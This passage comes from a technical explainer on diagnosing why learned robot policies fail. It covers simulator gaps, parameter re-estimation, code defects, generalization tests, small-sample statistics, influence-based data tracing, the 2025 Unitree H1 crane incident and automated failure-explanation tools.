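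Dao and Fern tested both approaches in simulation, where they knew the true friction and motor inertia. They added random motor forces and shifted the logs by 20 to 100 ms. At the highest noise level, comparing the onboard measurements moment by moment gave values that were wrong by 86% on average, while comparing them as sorted lists gave an average error of 19%.

Matching motion doesn't always rule out a simulation gap. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes a drone policy that flew through a series of narrow openings in simulation but failed at the second or third on the real aircraft. After the first opening, the real and simulated drones showed no significant difference in position or motion. One suggested explanation is that the policy's memory of earlier observations had already diverged. To check that, engineers have to compare the policy's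 inputs and memory between simulation and the real flight, as well as the drone's position.

### Trying a second simulator

Simulators calculate contact differently, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator it trained in, for example by relying on a foot that sticks when it should slide. If the policy fails in a second simulator, its success probably depended on a quirk of the first. The Shanghai team recommends an easier version of this test, rerunning successful motions in the original simulator with smaller time steps, tighter numerical tolerances or slightly different contact settings.

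Success in both simulators is weaker evidence, because both may omit the motor delay, and the policy would then still fail on the robot.

The test can also reveal code defects if engineers run it with the robot's own software. *Behavior Foundations for Quadruped Robots* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the real robot and the MuJoCo simulator receive commands and report state in the same format, so the robot's controller can run in the simulator first. If a policy works in MuJoCo with the training software but fails there with the robot's software, the robot's software or its settings are at fault. If it works with both and fails only on the real robot, the remaining possible causes are the physics, the hardware and any code below the shared interface, such as the motor drivers.

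### Rebuilding the failing scene

The Shanghai team illustrates this test with an imagined fleet of robots that open office kitchen drawers. At one site, the robots approach and grip the handle correctly, but the drawer stalls. Engineers rebuild the scene from the logs and a scan, and the simulated robot makes the same approach and opens the drawer easily. Since the real and simulated runs match until the pull, the error is probably in the simulated drawer. The engineers then measure the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that were missing from the simulation.

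Rebuilt scenes don't always reproduce the real outcome. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replayed in simulation the commands from 300 real attempts to pack a toy. The simulated result matched the real one in 238 of them (79%). The match rates for two other tasks were 87% and 91%. The table shows the toy-packing counts and the explanations each outcome would leave open if the policy itself were running in both simulation and reality.

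| In simulation | On the real robot | Toy-packing replays | Explanations left open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | 106 | No problem in this situation, or two errors that cancel out | Change the speed, load or starting position |
| Passes | Fails | 37 | Sim-to-real gap, defect in the robot's software, hardware fault, or something missing from the simulated scene | Run the robot's software in the simulator, then compare motions |
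| Fails | Passes | 25 | Simulated physics that is too harsh, a wrong starting position, or a bug in the simulator or the grading code | Compare motions and check the grading |
| Fails | Fails | 132 | Poor training, a situation that training didn't cover, or a defect in software that both use | Check the policy's inputs, then try a familiar situation |

Of the 169 real failures, 37 (22%) succeeded when replayed in simulation. The researchers suspect that simplified contact or friction made the simulator too lenient. An investigator who rebuilt one of those 37 attempts in the simulator would see the same pattern that a code defect produces, even if the robot's software had no defects.

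### Defects that look like a simulation gap

The 40 ms delay in the elbow example could be a code defect. If the robot's software sends 50 commands a second and a faulty buffer holds each one back by two steps, the delay is 40 ms, and the arm moves as it would with slow motors. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by connecting the same software to a simulated arm, where the delay remains only if it comes from the buffer.

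*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot was trained to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. Freshly exported policies performed excellently in simulation but made the real robot tremble, veer and fall, without any error message. The exported file contained the right network, but the export program had written wrong values into the file's robot settings, which included the stiffness and damping of each joint.

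During training, the simulator had randomly varied the motors' stiffness and damping, among other things, to make the policy more robust. Shehata believes that the export program copied settings from the running simulation, so random training values ended up on the real robot. The account describes the mechanism only in general terms and doesn't say which values were wrong, but several details point to a code defect:

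- Exporting the policy again made the robot unstable in a different way each time. A real difference in physics would not change because somebody saved a file again.
- An automatic check could identify a corrupted file from the file alone, without a robot or a simulator.
- Correcting the settings took seconds and left the network's weights unchanged.

The network's outputs were correct, so a parity test might have missed this defect unless engineers also compared the stiffness and damping that the software sends to the motors.

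The same robot also had a gap between simulated and real sensing. Its estimate of its own position drifted, but the simulator had added only small random errors that averaged out to zero. The policy acted on the estimate and moved to correct errors that did not exist. Correcting a file could not fix this, so Shehata added drift to the simulation and retrained the policy. The earlier policy had finished the dance only on a foam mat with somebody steadying the robot, while the retrained one danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling. The trials didn't keep the floor or the operator the same, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The retrained policy scored lower in simulation, 35.4 compared with 40.3, so choosing by that score would have meant picking the worse policy.

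Retraining can hide a defect, as with the stale calibration file. A robot's orientation is often stored as four numbers, and reversing all four signs describes the same orientation. If the simulator uses one version and the robot sometimes reports the other, a policy may respond as if the robot had turned. *RDGen* (2026) solved this by giving the policy both versions in a consistent order during training. The fix was reasonable, but its success doesn't mean that the simulated physics was wrong.

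Converting the data without retraining is a better diagnostic. *The Robot Is Not Its Description* (2026) considers the same robot described with a different joint order, axis direction or zero position. If the policy is deterministic, converting all the inputs and actions restores the original behavior, apart from rounding. If engineers correct the joint angles but leave other inputs in the wrong order, the robot still misbehaves, and they may wrongly rule out a code defect.

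### Re-estimating the physical parameters

If the software passes these tests, engineers can measure the robot again and put better values into the simulator. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, did this for several legged robots, including ANYmal, which has four legs and weighs 53 kg:

1. They hung the robot in the air and swung its joints back and forth at increasing frequencies for about 20 seconds.
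2. They sent the same joint targets to 4,096 simulated copies, each with different parameters. Every joint had a value for inertia, damping, friction and zero position, and the whole robot had one delay. For 12 joints, that makes 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters.
3. A search program favored the copies with the smallest error, varied their parameters and repeated the comparison. This took 10 to 24 hours.
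4. They trained a new walking policy in the fitted simulator.

The fitted delay was 7.5 ms. A policy trained with only the robot's nominal description lost control after about 3 seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy trained in the fitted simulator walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. Both policies had the same training environment and rewards, so this is good evidence that the simulator's errors caused the fall. The comparison doesn't show which parameter mattered, because all of them changed together. Engineers could find out by resetting one parameter at a time to its old value.

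Dao and Fern deliberately created a simulation gap by tying a spring to the right rear leg of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. With its original policy, the robot drifted more than 2 meters off course in four-second trials and failed completely when told to walk sideways in one direction. They recorded 64 four-second runs and trained a small neural network to add the missing force to that leg in the simulator. After further training in the corrected simulator, the policy drifted at most about 0.4 meters.

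The correction clearly worked, but the experiment was easier than a real diagnosis because the researchers knew which joint had the spring and corrected only that one. An investigator would usually have to find the joint first.

### Can engineers tune a simulator to reproduce any failure?

With enough adjustable parameters, a simulator may reproduce a failure for the wrong reason. In the elbow example, an engineer who has only the recording at 2 rad/s could match it perfectly with a 0.08 rad error in the zero position, although the real cause is a delay. The Shanghai team warns that different combinations of motor strength, load and control settings can produce nearly identical motion.

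Repeated attempts can also make a wrong simulator look right. When a run that succeeded on the real robot fails in simulation, the procedure in *R2S-Eval* (2026) moves the objects by up to 1 cm, turns them and tries again, with a limit of eight attempts. This is sensible when small errors in the starting position change the outcome. But if a wrong simulator had a 30% chance of reproducing the success on each attempt, it would have a 94% chance of doing so at least once in eight independent attempts.

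The usual reply is to test on held-out motions, which are recordings that were not used for fitting. With the wrong zero position, the simulator would predict an error of +0.08 rad when the elbow moves backward at 1 rad/s. The measured error would be −0.04 rad, which rules out the wrong zero position as the explanation. Bjelonic and colleagues tested their fitted simulators on held-out motor settings and joint movements, and the simulated motion still followed the real one closely. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) reports an average error of 7.5 milliradians on held-out motions for its fitted motor model, compared with 14.2 for a model trained on a test stand.

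Making more parameters adjustable doesn't guarantee a good fit. When Dao and Fern simulated the spring and tried to imitate it by adjusting only friction and motor inertia, the search became unstable, and policies trained on the results walked much worse than the original. A neural network that can add any force is more flexible, so it needs stricter testing.

Held-out motions test whether the simulator predicts well, but not whether its parameters are physically right. Bjelonic and colleagues tested a single motor whose inertia they could calculate. With some of the motor's built-in software switched on, every fit gave an extra inertia of about 0.008 kg·m², roughly half the motor's real value, although nobody had added any mass. The software changed the motion, and the simulator could represent that change only as added inertia. A bug in that software could distort the fitted parameters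 in the same way and pass every held-out test, because it would affect those recordings too. Engineers have to compare the fitted values with independent measurements or calculations to catch it.

Held-out motions should also resemble the failure, because a simulator that accurately predicts how legs swing in the air may still be wrong about a slippery floor. The most convincing test is to fit the parameters without using the failure, hold them constant, and then run the original policy in a simulated reconstruction of the failure scene. If the policy fails in the same way, and still succeeds in simulated scenes where the real robot succeeded, a simulation gap is a strong explanation.

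## How is it shown that a learned policy failed to generalize?

Investigators need evidence that ties the failure to something missing from the policy's training. Finding no code defect, simulation gap or hardware fault is not enough, because they may have overlooked one. Suppose the cup-grasping arm keeps missing glass cups, and investigators search its software at length and find no defect. Three kinds of positive evidence would suggest a generalization failure, though each alone could have another explanation.

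| Evidence | In the glass cup case | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure follows a condition | The arm misses glass cups but picks up ceramic ones from the same spots | A depth sensor that gets no reading from glass |
| The condition is rare or absent in the training data | None of 5,000 demonstrations includes a glass cup | Coincidence, since training data lacks many things that do no harm |
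| Removing the condition or adding data removes the failure | The arm succeeds with a taped cup, and with bare glass after retraining | Retraining that taught the policy to compensate for a defect |

All three together are much harder to attribute to another cause. The retraining also needs a control, in which engineers retrain a second copy of the policy on the same number of extra demonstrations with ceramic cups. If both copies improve equally, the problem was too little training in general rather than the glass.

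### Changing one thing at a time

To find the condition under which a policy fails, engineers take a task it normally completes and change one factor while holding the rest fixed. *WISE* (2026) describes a protocol for real robots in which researchers raise or lower the workstation, turn off the lamps used during training, add unfamiliar objects or reword the instruction. They make each change separately and use the same setups for every policy.

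Simulators allow many more trials. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied seven kinds of change to LIBERO, the simulated tasks that Tai used. They tested ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) and found that moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. The table compares their results for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the ten models, with newer results from *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

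| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | ΔWAM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

Changing the starting pose hardly affects ΔWAM's success rate, but changing the camera still reduces it by more than a third. Another model in the same comparison handled camera changes better, with a 75.8% success rate. Lighting and background changes are now minor problems for the better models, and ABot-M0 succeeds about 94% to 95% of the time on both.

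These figures do not establish that camera changes are inherently harder for a policy than lamp changes, because the categories differ in how severe the changes are, as *RoboSeed* warns. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much severity matters by testing two VLAs under 268 settings. When the starting pose changed, the models kept between 14% and 89% of their normal performance on average, depending on the setting. When diffuse light changed, they never fell below about 92%. An investigator therefore has to test a factor at roughly the strength it had during the failure. The test also has to use the policy that failed, because the same change can affect two policies differently, as when a 30-degree image rotation produced scores 41 points apart in the two models.

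Changing one factor at a time also misses failures that occur only when several factors change at once. Xiao and colleagues picked three especially harmful combinations of changes and tested 12 vision-language-action models on them. On average, the models kept 16.5% of their normal performance when the changes came from one category, such as disturbances to the arm's motion, and 2.9% when they came from three categories.

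A policy can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Rewording instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT's performance, so Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, and its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to go for the original object. The models had apparently learned which motion goes with which scene. Moving the target object also caused large drops in success, while adding distracting objects hardly affected several of the models.

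### What ten trials can show

Simulated tests can run thousands of times, but tests on real robots usually can't. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that practical constraints often limit real-robot tests to 10 to 60 trials.

Suppose an arm picks up a cup in 9 of 10 trials under the usual lights and 6 of 10 with a lamp off. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the lamp made no difference. The 5 failures could be placed among the 20 trials in 15,504 ways, and in 4,704 of those the two groups differ by at least three successes in either direction. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4,704 / 15,504, or about 0.30.

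With the same success rates in 20 trials per condition, p falls to about 0.065, and with 30 trials it falls to 0.015. Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 356 trials per policy. The same formula gives about 32 for a difference between 60% and 90%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

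Testing more factors produces more false alarms. If engineers test seven harmless factors at the 5% level, they have a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of wrongly flagging at least one as a cause. They should retest any flagged factor with new trials.

Engineers can match the trials by putting the cup in the same place twice, once with the lamp on and once with it off. They then count only the pairs in which the outcome changed. This comparison, called McNemar's test, needs at least six such pairs, all changing in the same direction, to reach the 5% significance level.

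Snyder and colleagues save trials by letting engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their test can compare one policy under two conditions. It starts with an evidence score of 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the trial scores, from 0 to 1, in the two conditions, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1, set from earlier pairs. At the 5% level, testing stops when the running score reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. If ξ stayed at 0.5 and the arm always succeeded with the lamp on and failed with it off, testing would stop after eight pairs, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. A grasp that nearly worked can receive partial credit. In the team's tests, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods that fix the number in advance.

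*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tested matters rather than the number of trials. Ten attempts on one glass cup are evidence about that cup, but they don't support a claim about glass cups in general.

### Was the condition missing from training?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), in which Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues moved the base of a robot arm. The arm was controlled by a version of the vision-language-action model π0.5 that had scored 95% on picking and placing objects in its original workspace. After the move, when an object was still within the range covered by the policy's fine-tuning data, the arm succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 trials. When the same object was outside that range, the arm succeeded in only 0 to 2 out of 10, and every failure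 was a missed grasp.

Ten trials are enough to detect a difference this large, since even 9 against 2 gives a p-value of about 0.005. A stale calibration file is an unlikely cause, because it would probably have caused grasps inside the range to fail too.

The repair in this experiment is weaker evidence. A person watched a failure and wrote a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which software turned into a brief, fixed adjustment to the arm's motion. With the original object, the arm then succeeded 10 times out of 10. But such an adjustment would correct a calibration error just as well, so the success doesn't show that training data was missing. Adding demonstrations from the new positions would have tested that directly.

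It is easier to establish what a policy saw in training when the policy is small. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy called ACT from scratch on 100 demonstrations per task, none of which included the changes they later tested. Changes in appearance reduced its success by about 29% on average. They also trained π0.5 on the same demonstrations, and its success fell by only 8% to 10%, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on a large collection of other data. But π0.5 also has a much larger vision network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra data from that of the larger network. Someone would also have to search the earlier data to establish that π0.5 had never seen a particular table color.

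Xiao and colleagues also gathered the third kind of evidence. They collected scenes in which all 12 models had failed every time, set some aside for testing, and used the rest to build training data that covered the weaknesses they had found. Fine-tuning π0.5 on this data raised its success rate on the held-out scenes by 72.4 percentage points. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning from new starting positions, so the gain isn't the result of choosing scenes where it had been unlucky. However, there were only six held-out scenes.

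For one of the harmful combinations, they also ran a test similar to the control with ceramic cups. Training on that combination raised π0.5's score by 31.8 points, while training on a larger set of demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus, which changes one factor at a time, raised it by 10.9. More data therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement, although the two sets also differed in their scenes.

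An unfamiliar condition doesn't always explain the failure. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of spatial reasoning, the 12 models averaged only 16.0% on familiar kinds of task and 8.4% on unfamiliar kinds, so the 8.4% alone would overstate how badly they failed to generalize.

Sometimes the unfamiliar condition is the simulator. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) ran Octo, a policy trained on real robots, in a simulation of industrial work. Its performance fell sharply, though the task and the images had changed little. Using a method that highlights which parts of an image influenced the output, they concluded that Octo was poor at coping with the new images and at connecting words to objects. The unfamiliar image style reflects both a gap in Octo's training and an inaccuracy in the simulator. Making the simulated images more realistic might work, and so might retraining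 Octo on simulated images, so a successful fix would not show whether to classify the failure as a simulator fault or a failure to generalize.

### Estimating the effect of each visual corruption

Several visual problems can occur together, and an average failure rate for fog doesn't reveal whether clearing the fog would have saved a particular attempt. Measuring that directly means running the robot many times from the same position, with and without the fog. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, estimate it from a single picture and the instruction. The quantity they want is

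Δₖ = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s)

Here r is the probability that the policy fails, s is the scene and instruction, c is the set of corruptions present, and k is one of them. If a policy fails 80% of the time with both fog and blur but 30% of the time with blur alone, Δ for fog is 0.5.

The method works as follows:

1. The researchers run the policy under known corruptions and record the pictures, the instruction, the corruptions present and whether the attempt failed.
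2. A ready-made network called SigLIP turns each picture and instruction into a list of numbers. One new network condenses this into a description of the scene. Another produces a separate block of numbers for each type of corruption.
3. Training makes each block indicate whether its corruption is present and pushes it toward zero when the corruption is absent. It also discourages the scene description from carrying information about corruptions, because the failure prediction could otherwise rely on that and bypass the blocks.
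4. A further network learns to predict failure from the scene description and the blocks. Training also pushes its prediction after a block is set to zero toward its average prediction for pictures without that corruption.
5. For a new picture, the program sets the fog block to zero, leaves everything else alone, and reports how far the predicted risk falls.

In simulation, the team tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on ten LIBERO tasks with six corruptions: altered lighting, a different table, a shifted viewpoint, an added object, blur and fog. They ran 2,500 attempts per policy, some with one of 17 combinations of corruptions, and used 60% of the attempts for training. The table gives the average error in Δ on held-out attempts. The comparison models are general vision-language models that were given a few examples and rated how responsible each corruption was,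 from 0 to 10.

| Method | OpenVLA, one corruption | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one corruption | π0.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobolewski and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.246 | 0.308 | 0.405 | 0.310 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.245 | 0.292 | 0.336 | 0.307 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a responsibility score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70-point fall in risk. A better measure is how much benefit an engineer would lose by fixing the corruption a method ranks first instead of the best one to fix. For OpenVLA, the average loss was 0.011 with the new method and 0.098 with the best of the general models. For π0.5, it was 0.005 and 0.026. The general models mostly recognized which corruptions were present but were worse at judging which ones mattered to a particular policy, understandably, since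 they had seen only a handful of its attempts.

The method also works when two causes are each enough to produce a failure, a case that testing one cause at a time can miss. With bad lighting and a shifted viewpoint, it estimated that correcting the lighting alone would lower OpenVLA's risk by 0.04, correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The measured reduction from correcting both was 0.85.

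The hardware tests used a Franka arm told to put a cube in a bowl, with 25 attempts in each of six conditions. The estimated and measured values of Δ were both 0.96 for near-darkness and both 0.56 for fog. The estimate was 0.27 for blur and 0.03 for a distracting object, compared with measured values of 0.24 and 0.04. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the measured values include attempts used for training, and 0.04 is one attempt in 25. The fog and blur were digital effects added to the camera images.

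The measured values are averages over many attempts, so these tests don't directly check whether Δ is right for an individual scene, which is what an investigator wants to know. There is some indirect support, since the estimate for fog changed with the fog's thickness and the model predicted failures among corrupted attempts better than the average rates did.

The method works only for corruptions that the researchers knew about and labeled in advance. It can often flag a picture with an unknown problem as unlike anything in its training, but it can't estimate the effect of removing that problem. It also doesn't explain where a corruption came from. If it identifies blur as the cause of a failure, the policy may have lacked blurred training pictures, or the lens may be dirty.

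### Tracing a failure to particular demonstrations

The most direct way to find out whether a demonstration contributed to a failure is to remove it, retrain the policy and test again. Doing this for each of several hundred demonstrations would be very expensive. Influence functions, as *TUCO* (2026) explains, avoid the retraining by estimating the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight:

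influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

The last term, ∇ℓ, is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases the example's training error fastest, so training on the example moves the weights the opposite way. H describes how the total training error curves, which determines how far the weights would move. The first term, ∇f, converts that movement into a change in the quantity the engineers are measuring.

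A robot's success depends on a long series of actions and on the physical world, so it is hard to trace back to individual training demonstrations. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's influence on success by running the policy and scoring each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how strongly the demonstration encouraged the actions the policy took in each attempt, multiplies that by the attempt's score, and averages the results over all attempts. If a demonstration encouraged the actions in two failed attempts by 2 units each and those in a successful one by 1 unit, its influence is (−2 − 2 + 1) / 3 = −1, so removing it should help.

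In one test of CUPID, a method for selecting training data, a Franka arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change that the robot couldn't see and that made sliding unreliable. The policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies retrained on the data it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

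In another test, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. Both motions were equally common in training, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. With a white background at test time, the policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). After CUPID removed many of the misleading demonstrations, a retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.007 for the difference.

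In the bookshelf result, white backgrounds and stacked books were both in the training data but seldom appeared together. An investigator who checked for each condition separately would have found both and could have missed that the combination was rare.

Agia and colleagues retrained the policies, so their evidence doesn't rest on the influence estimates alone. Without retraining, an investigator has only a list of demonstrations that may have contributed to the failure. The estimates are noisy when there are few test attempts, although about 25 to 100 were enough to rank the demonstrations in their simulated tasks. Calculating them takes about as much computing as training the policy. It also requires the original demonstrations and the network's weights, which outsiders rarely have.

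### The Unitree H1 video of July 2025

In July 2025, a video spread of a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid robot, thrashing while it hung from a crane. The whole apparatus then crashed down, narrowly missing people nearby. Ngo (2025) reported in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that the video came from Cix Liv of REK, which develops remotely piloted fighting robots. Liv wrote that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" and attributed the incident to human error.

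Nobody has independently verified the clip or the explanation, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Even if Liv's account is accurate, it fits at least three diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure | Training records with no hanging robots; the same policy thrashing in a simulator when the robot hangs but not when it stands; calm behavior after retraining with hanging robots |
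| Operator error | Instructions that forbid running this policy off the ground, and a log showing that a trained operator started it anyway |
| Missing software check | Startup code that never checks whether the feet carry weight, and a test in which adding that check keeps the policy from starting |

The first diagnosis is plausible. A policy that has learned to balance by pushing against the floor may keep making corrections that have no effect in the air, and each one could lead to a larger one. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) notes that several conventional balance methods also assume steady contact with the ground and fail in the air unless something switches them off. In the same study, a simulated robot with a learned policy landed safely after drops of up to 0.55 meters, so learned control can handle brief periods off the ground. Hanging from a crane lasts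 much longer, and its effect would depend on what the H1's policy had practiced.

Liv himself attributes the failure to operator error, and his advice to others, "Don't do that", is sensible. But operator error would be a weak explanation if nobody had warned the operators. People often hang humanoid robots from a crane or frame during tests to catch them if they fall, so starting a policy with the feet off the ground is an easy mistake. According to Ngo, another H1 had thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory that May.

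A software check could prevent both the mistake and its consequences. *WoCoCo* (2024), which describes a learned whole-body controller for humanoids, lists as a limitation that nobody knows in advance when the controller will fail. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tries to provide a warning by training a network to estimate whether a Unitree G1 can still stop safely. A separate stop policy takes over when necessary, but it works by sending commands to a walking network, which may handle hanging in the air no better. A simpler check would block startup unless the feet carry weight. As with the arm's camera delay, whether the missing check is a code defect or a functional insufficiency depends on what the H1's specification required.

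All three diagnoses could be right, since a more broadly trained policy, a more careful operator or a working check might each have prevented the accident. The video also doesn't rule out an ordinary bug, such as the kind of wrong robot settings that made Shehata's G1 fall. The first step would be to load the exact policy file and robot settings into a simulator and run them twice, once with the robot's feet on the floor and then with them in the air. If the robot thrashed in both runs, that would cast doubt on Liv's explanation.

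## Can automated tools name the cause of a robot's failure?

Automated tools can often detect that a robot has failed and can sometimes locate the step where the failure began, but they are much worse at naming the cause. Nobody seems to have tested whether they can tell a code defect from a badly trained policy when either could have caused the failure.

People often confuse detecting a failure, locating it, and naming its cause. Suppose the cup-grasping arm closes its gripper on nothing. A tool detects the failure if it raises an alarm, and locates it if it reports that the approach succeeded but the grasp failed. Naming the cause means establishing that, say, an outdated calibration file sent the hand to the wrong place. A tool could detect every failure on time and locate the right step, and an engineer still wouldn't know whether to correct a file or retrain the policy.

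### MIND: reading a policy's internal features

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video doesn't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to separate such cases by examining the numbers inside the policy's neural network. Their method, MIND, has four parts:

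1. Finding features. A layer near the middle of the network produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. In OpenVLA, one of the VLAs they tested, the list has 4,096 numbers, and each number mixes many quantities. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each list from about 50 of 16,384 features.
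2. Naming them. The simulator labels every frame with facts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". A feature gets a fact as its name only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the fact is true. The name has to pass the same test on new attempts.
3. Raising the alarm. For each named feature, the program records whether it is active, how much of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was active for, and how often it has switched on or off. In the basic version, a weighted sum of these records gives a failure score. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.
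4. Writing the explanation. Because the score is a sum, the program can calculate how much each named feature added to it. A small language model turns the largest contributions and a timeline of the features into a short note, without seeing any pictures.

The autoencoder's training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ αᵢ

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and αᵢ is the strength of feature i. The squared difference penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the sum penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

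In one failed attempt to put a bowl on a plate, the feature for closing the gripper was active, but no feature for a grasped bowl activated, so the note described repeated closing without a grasp.

The alarm works well in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues moved and turned objects to make π0.5 fail more often. MIND caught 99% of the held-out failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A similar alarm using the network's raw numbers caught 95%, with 6% false alarms.

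The explanations are much weaker. In the same π0.5 test, 75% of the language model's answers about an attempt matched the internal record, but it chose the same failure category as the simulator for only 33% of the detected failures. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record matched the simulator for 36%. Similarly, for OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of answers matched the record, but the category was right for only 15 of 48 failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong categories to the list of named facts, which doesn't distinguish the types of failure well enough.

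Ahmed and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real arm, which had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts. The best of several alarms designed in advance caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes, though choosing the best alarm afterwards makes the result look better than it should. The team could score the notes for only 8 failures, because the robot's hand hid the lid in the others. The notes were right about 3 of those 8, and the mechanical rule was right about 4. In a cup-stacking task, the notes were right about 4 of 10 failures but described only 1 or 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal. These samples are too small to give a reliable success rate, but the results don't suggest that the explanations are more accurate on real hardware.

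Even a correct category only shows where in the task the robot failed. On the stove task, the most common confusion was between a lid that the robot never grasped and one that it grasped but didn't place, and neither description explains why the robot failed.

The features can also be misleading. When the team forced one of OpenVLA's named features to a high value, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motions. But in π0.5, forcing the feature named for movement along one axis cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A feature can be a reliable sign of an action and still make that action less likely, so its appearance in a note doesn't establish that it caused the robot's behavior.

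MIND might still help with code defects. If the robot converted the policy's output with the wrong statistics, the features could look normal while the arm moved the wrong way, and that mismatch would suggest the fault lay outside the policy. A stale image would be harder to spot because the features would reflect the old scene. The team did not test either case.

### Locating the stage that failed

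Locating a failure is easier when a simulator supplies the true position of everything. In *PACE-Bench*, Ta and Le (2026) ran three vision-language-action models on the same 380 simulated attempts. Their program checks whether the hand is near the right object, touching it and holding it, and whether the object has reached its target. It labels each failed attempt with the first required stage, in the task's normal order, that never happened.

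| Missing stage | π0.5 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Contact | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Grasp | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| Stable hold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Placing or inserting | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Unclassifiable | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| All failures | 10 | 35 | 110 |

About half of OpenVLA's failures came before it grasped the object, while half of π0.5's ten failures came while it was placing the object. Once any of the policies had grasped an object, it kept hold at least 98.5% of the time. An engineer could use this to decide which demonstrations to collect next, though ten failures is a very small sample for π0.5.

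Ta and Le call their labels "behavioral rather than causal" and warn against treating them as an exhaustive causal taxonomy. They haven't yet checked the labels against human judgments. If one of the policies had run with the wrong normalization statistics, as in Tai's experiment, its failures would have gone into the same rows of the table.

The label also depends on the rule used to assign it. Suppose a mobile robot stops too far from a table, so its hand touches a cup but can't grasp it. PACE-Bench's rule would label this a grasp failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, would blame the robot's position, because they look for the earliest error that the robot doesn't recover from within its next three attempts at a new plan.

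Wang and colleagues applied their rule to 81 failures of a simulated household robot. GPT-5.6 Sol examined each failure three times and suggested labels, which human reviewers checked. They attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation or the position of the robot's base, and 43 to handling objects.

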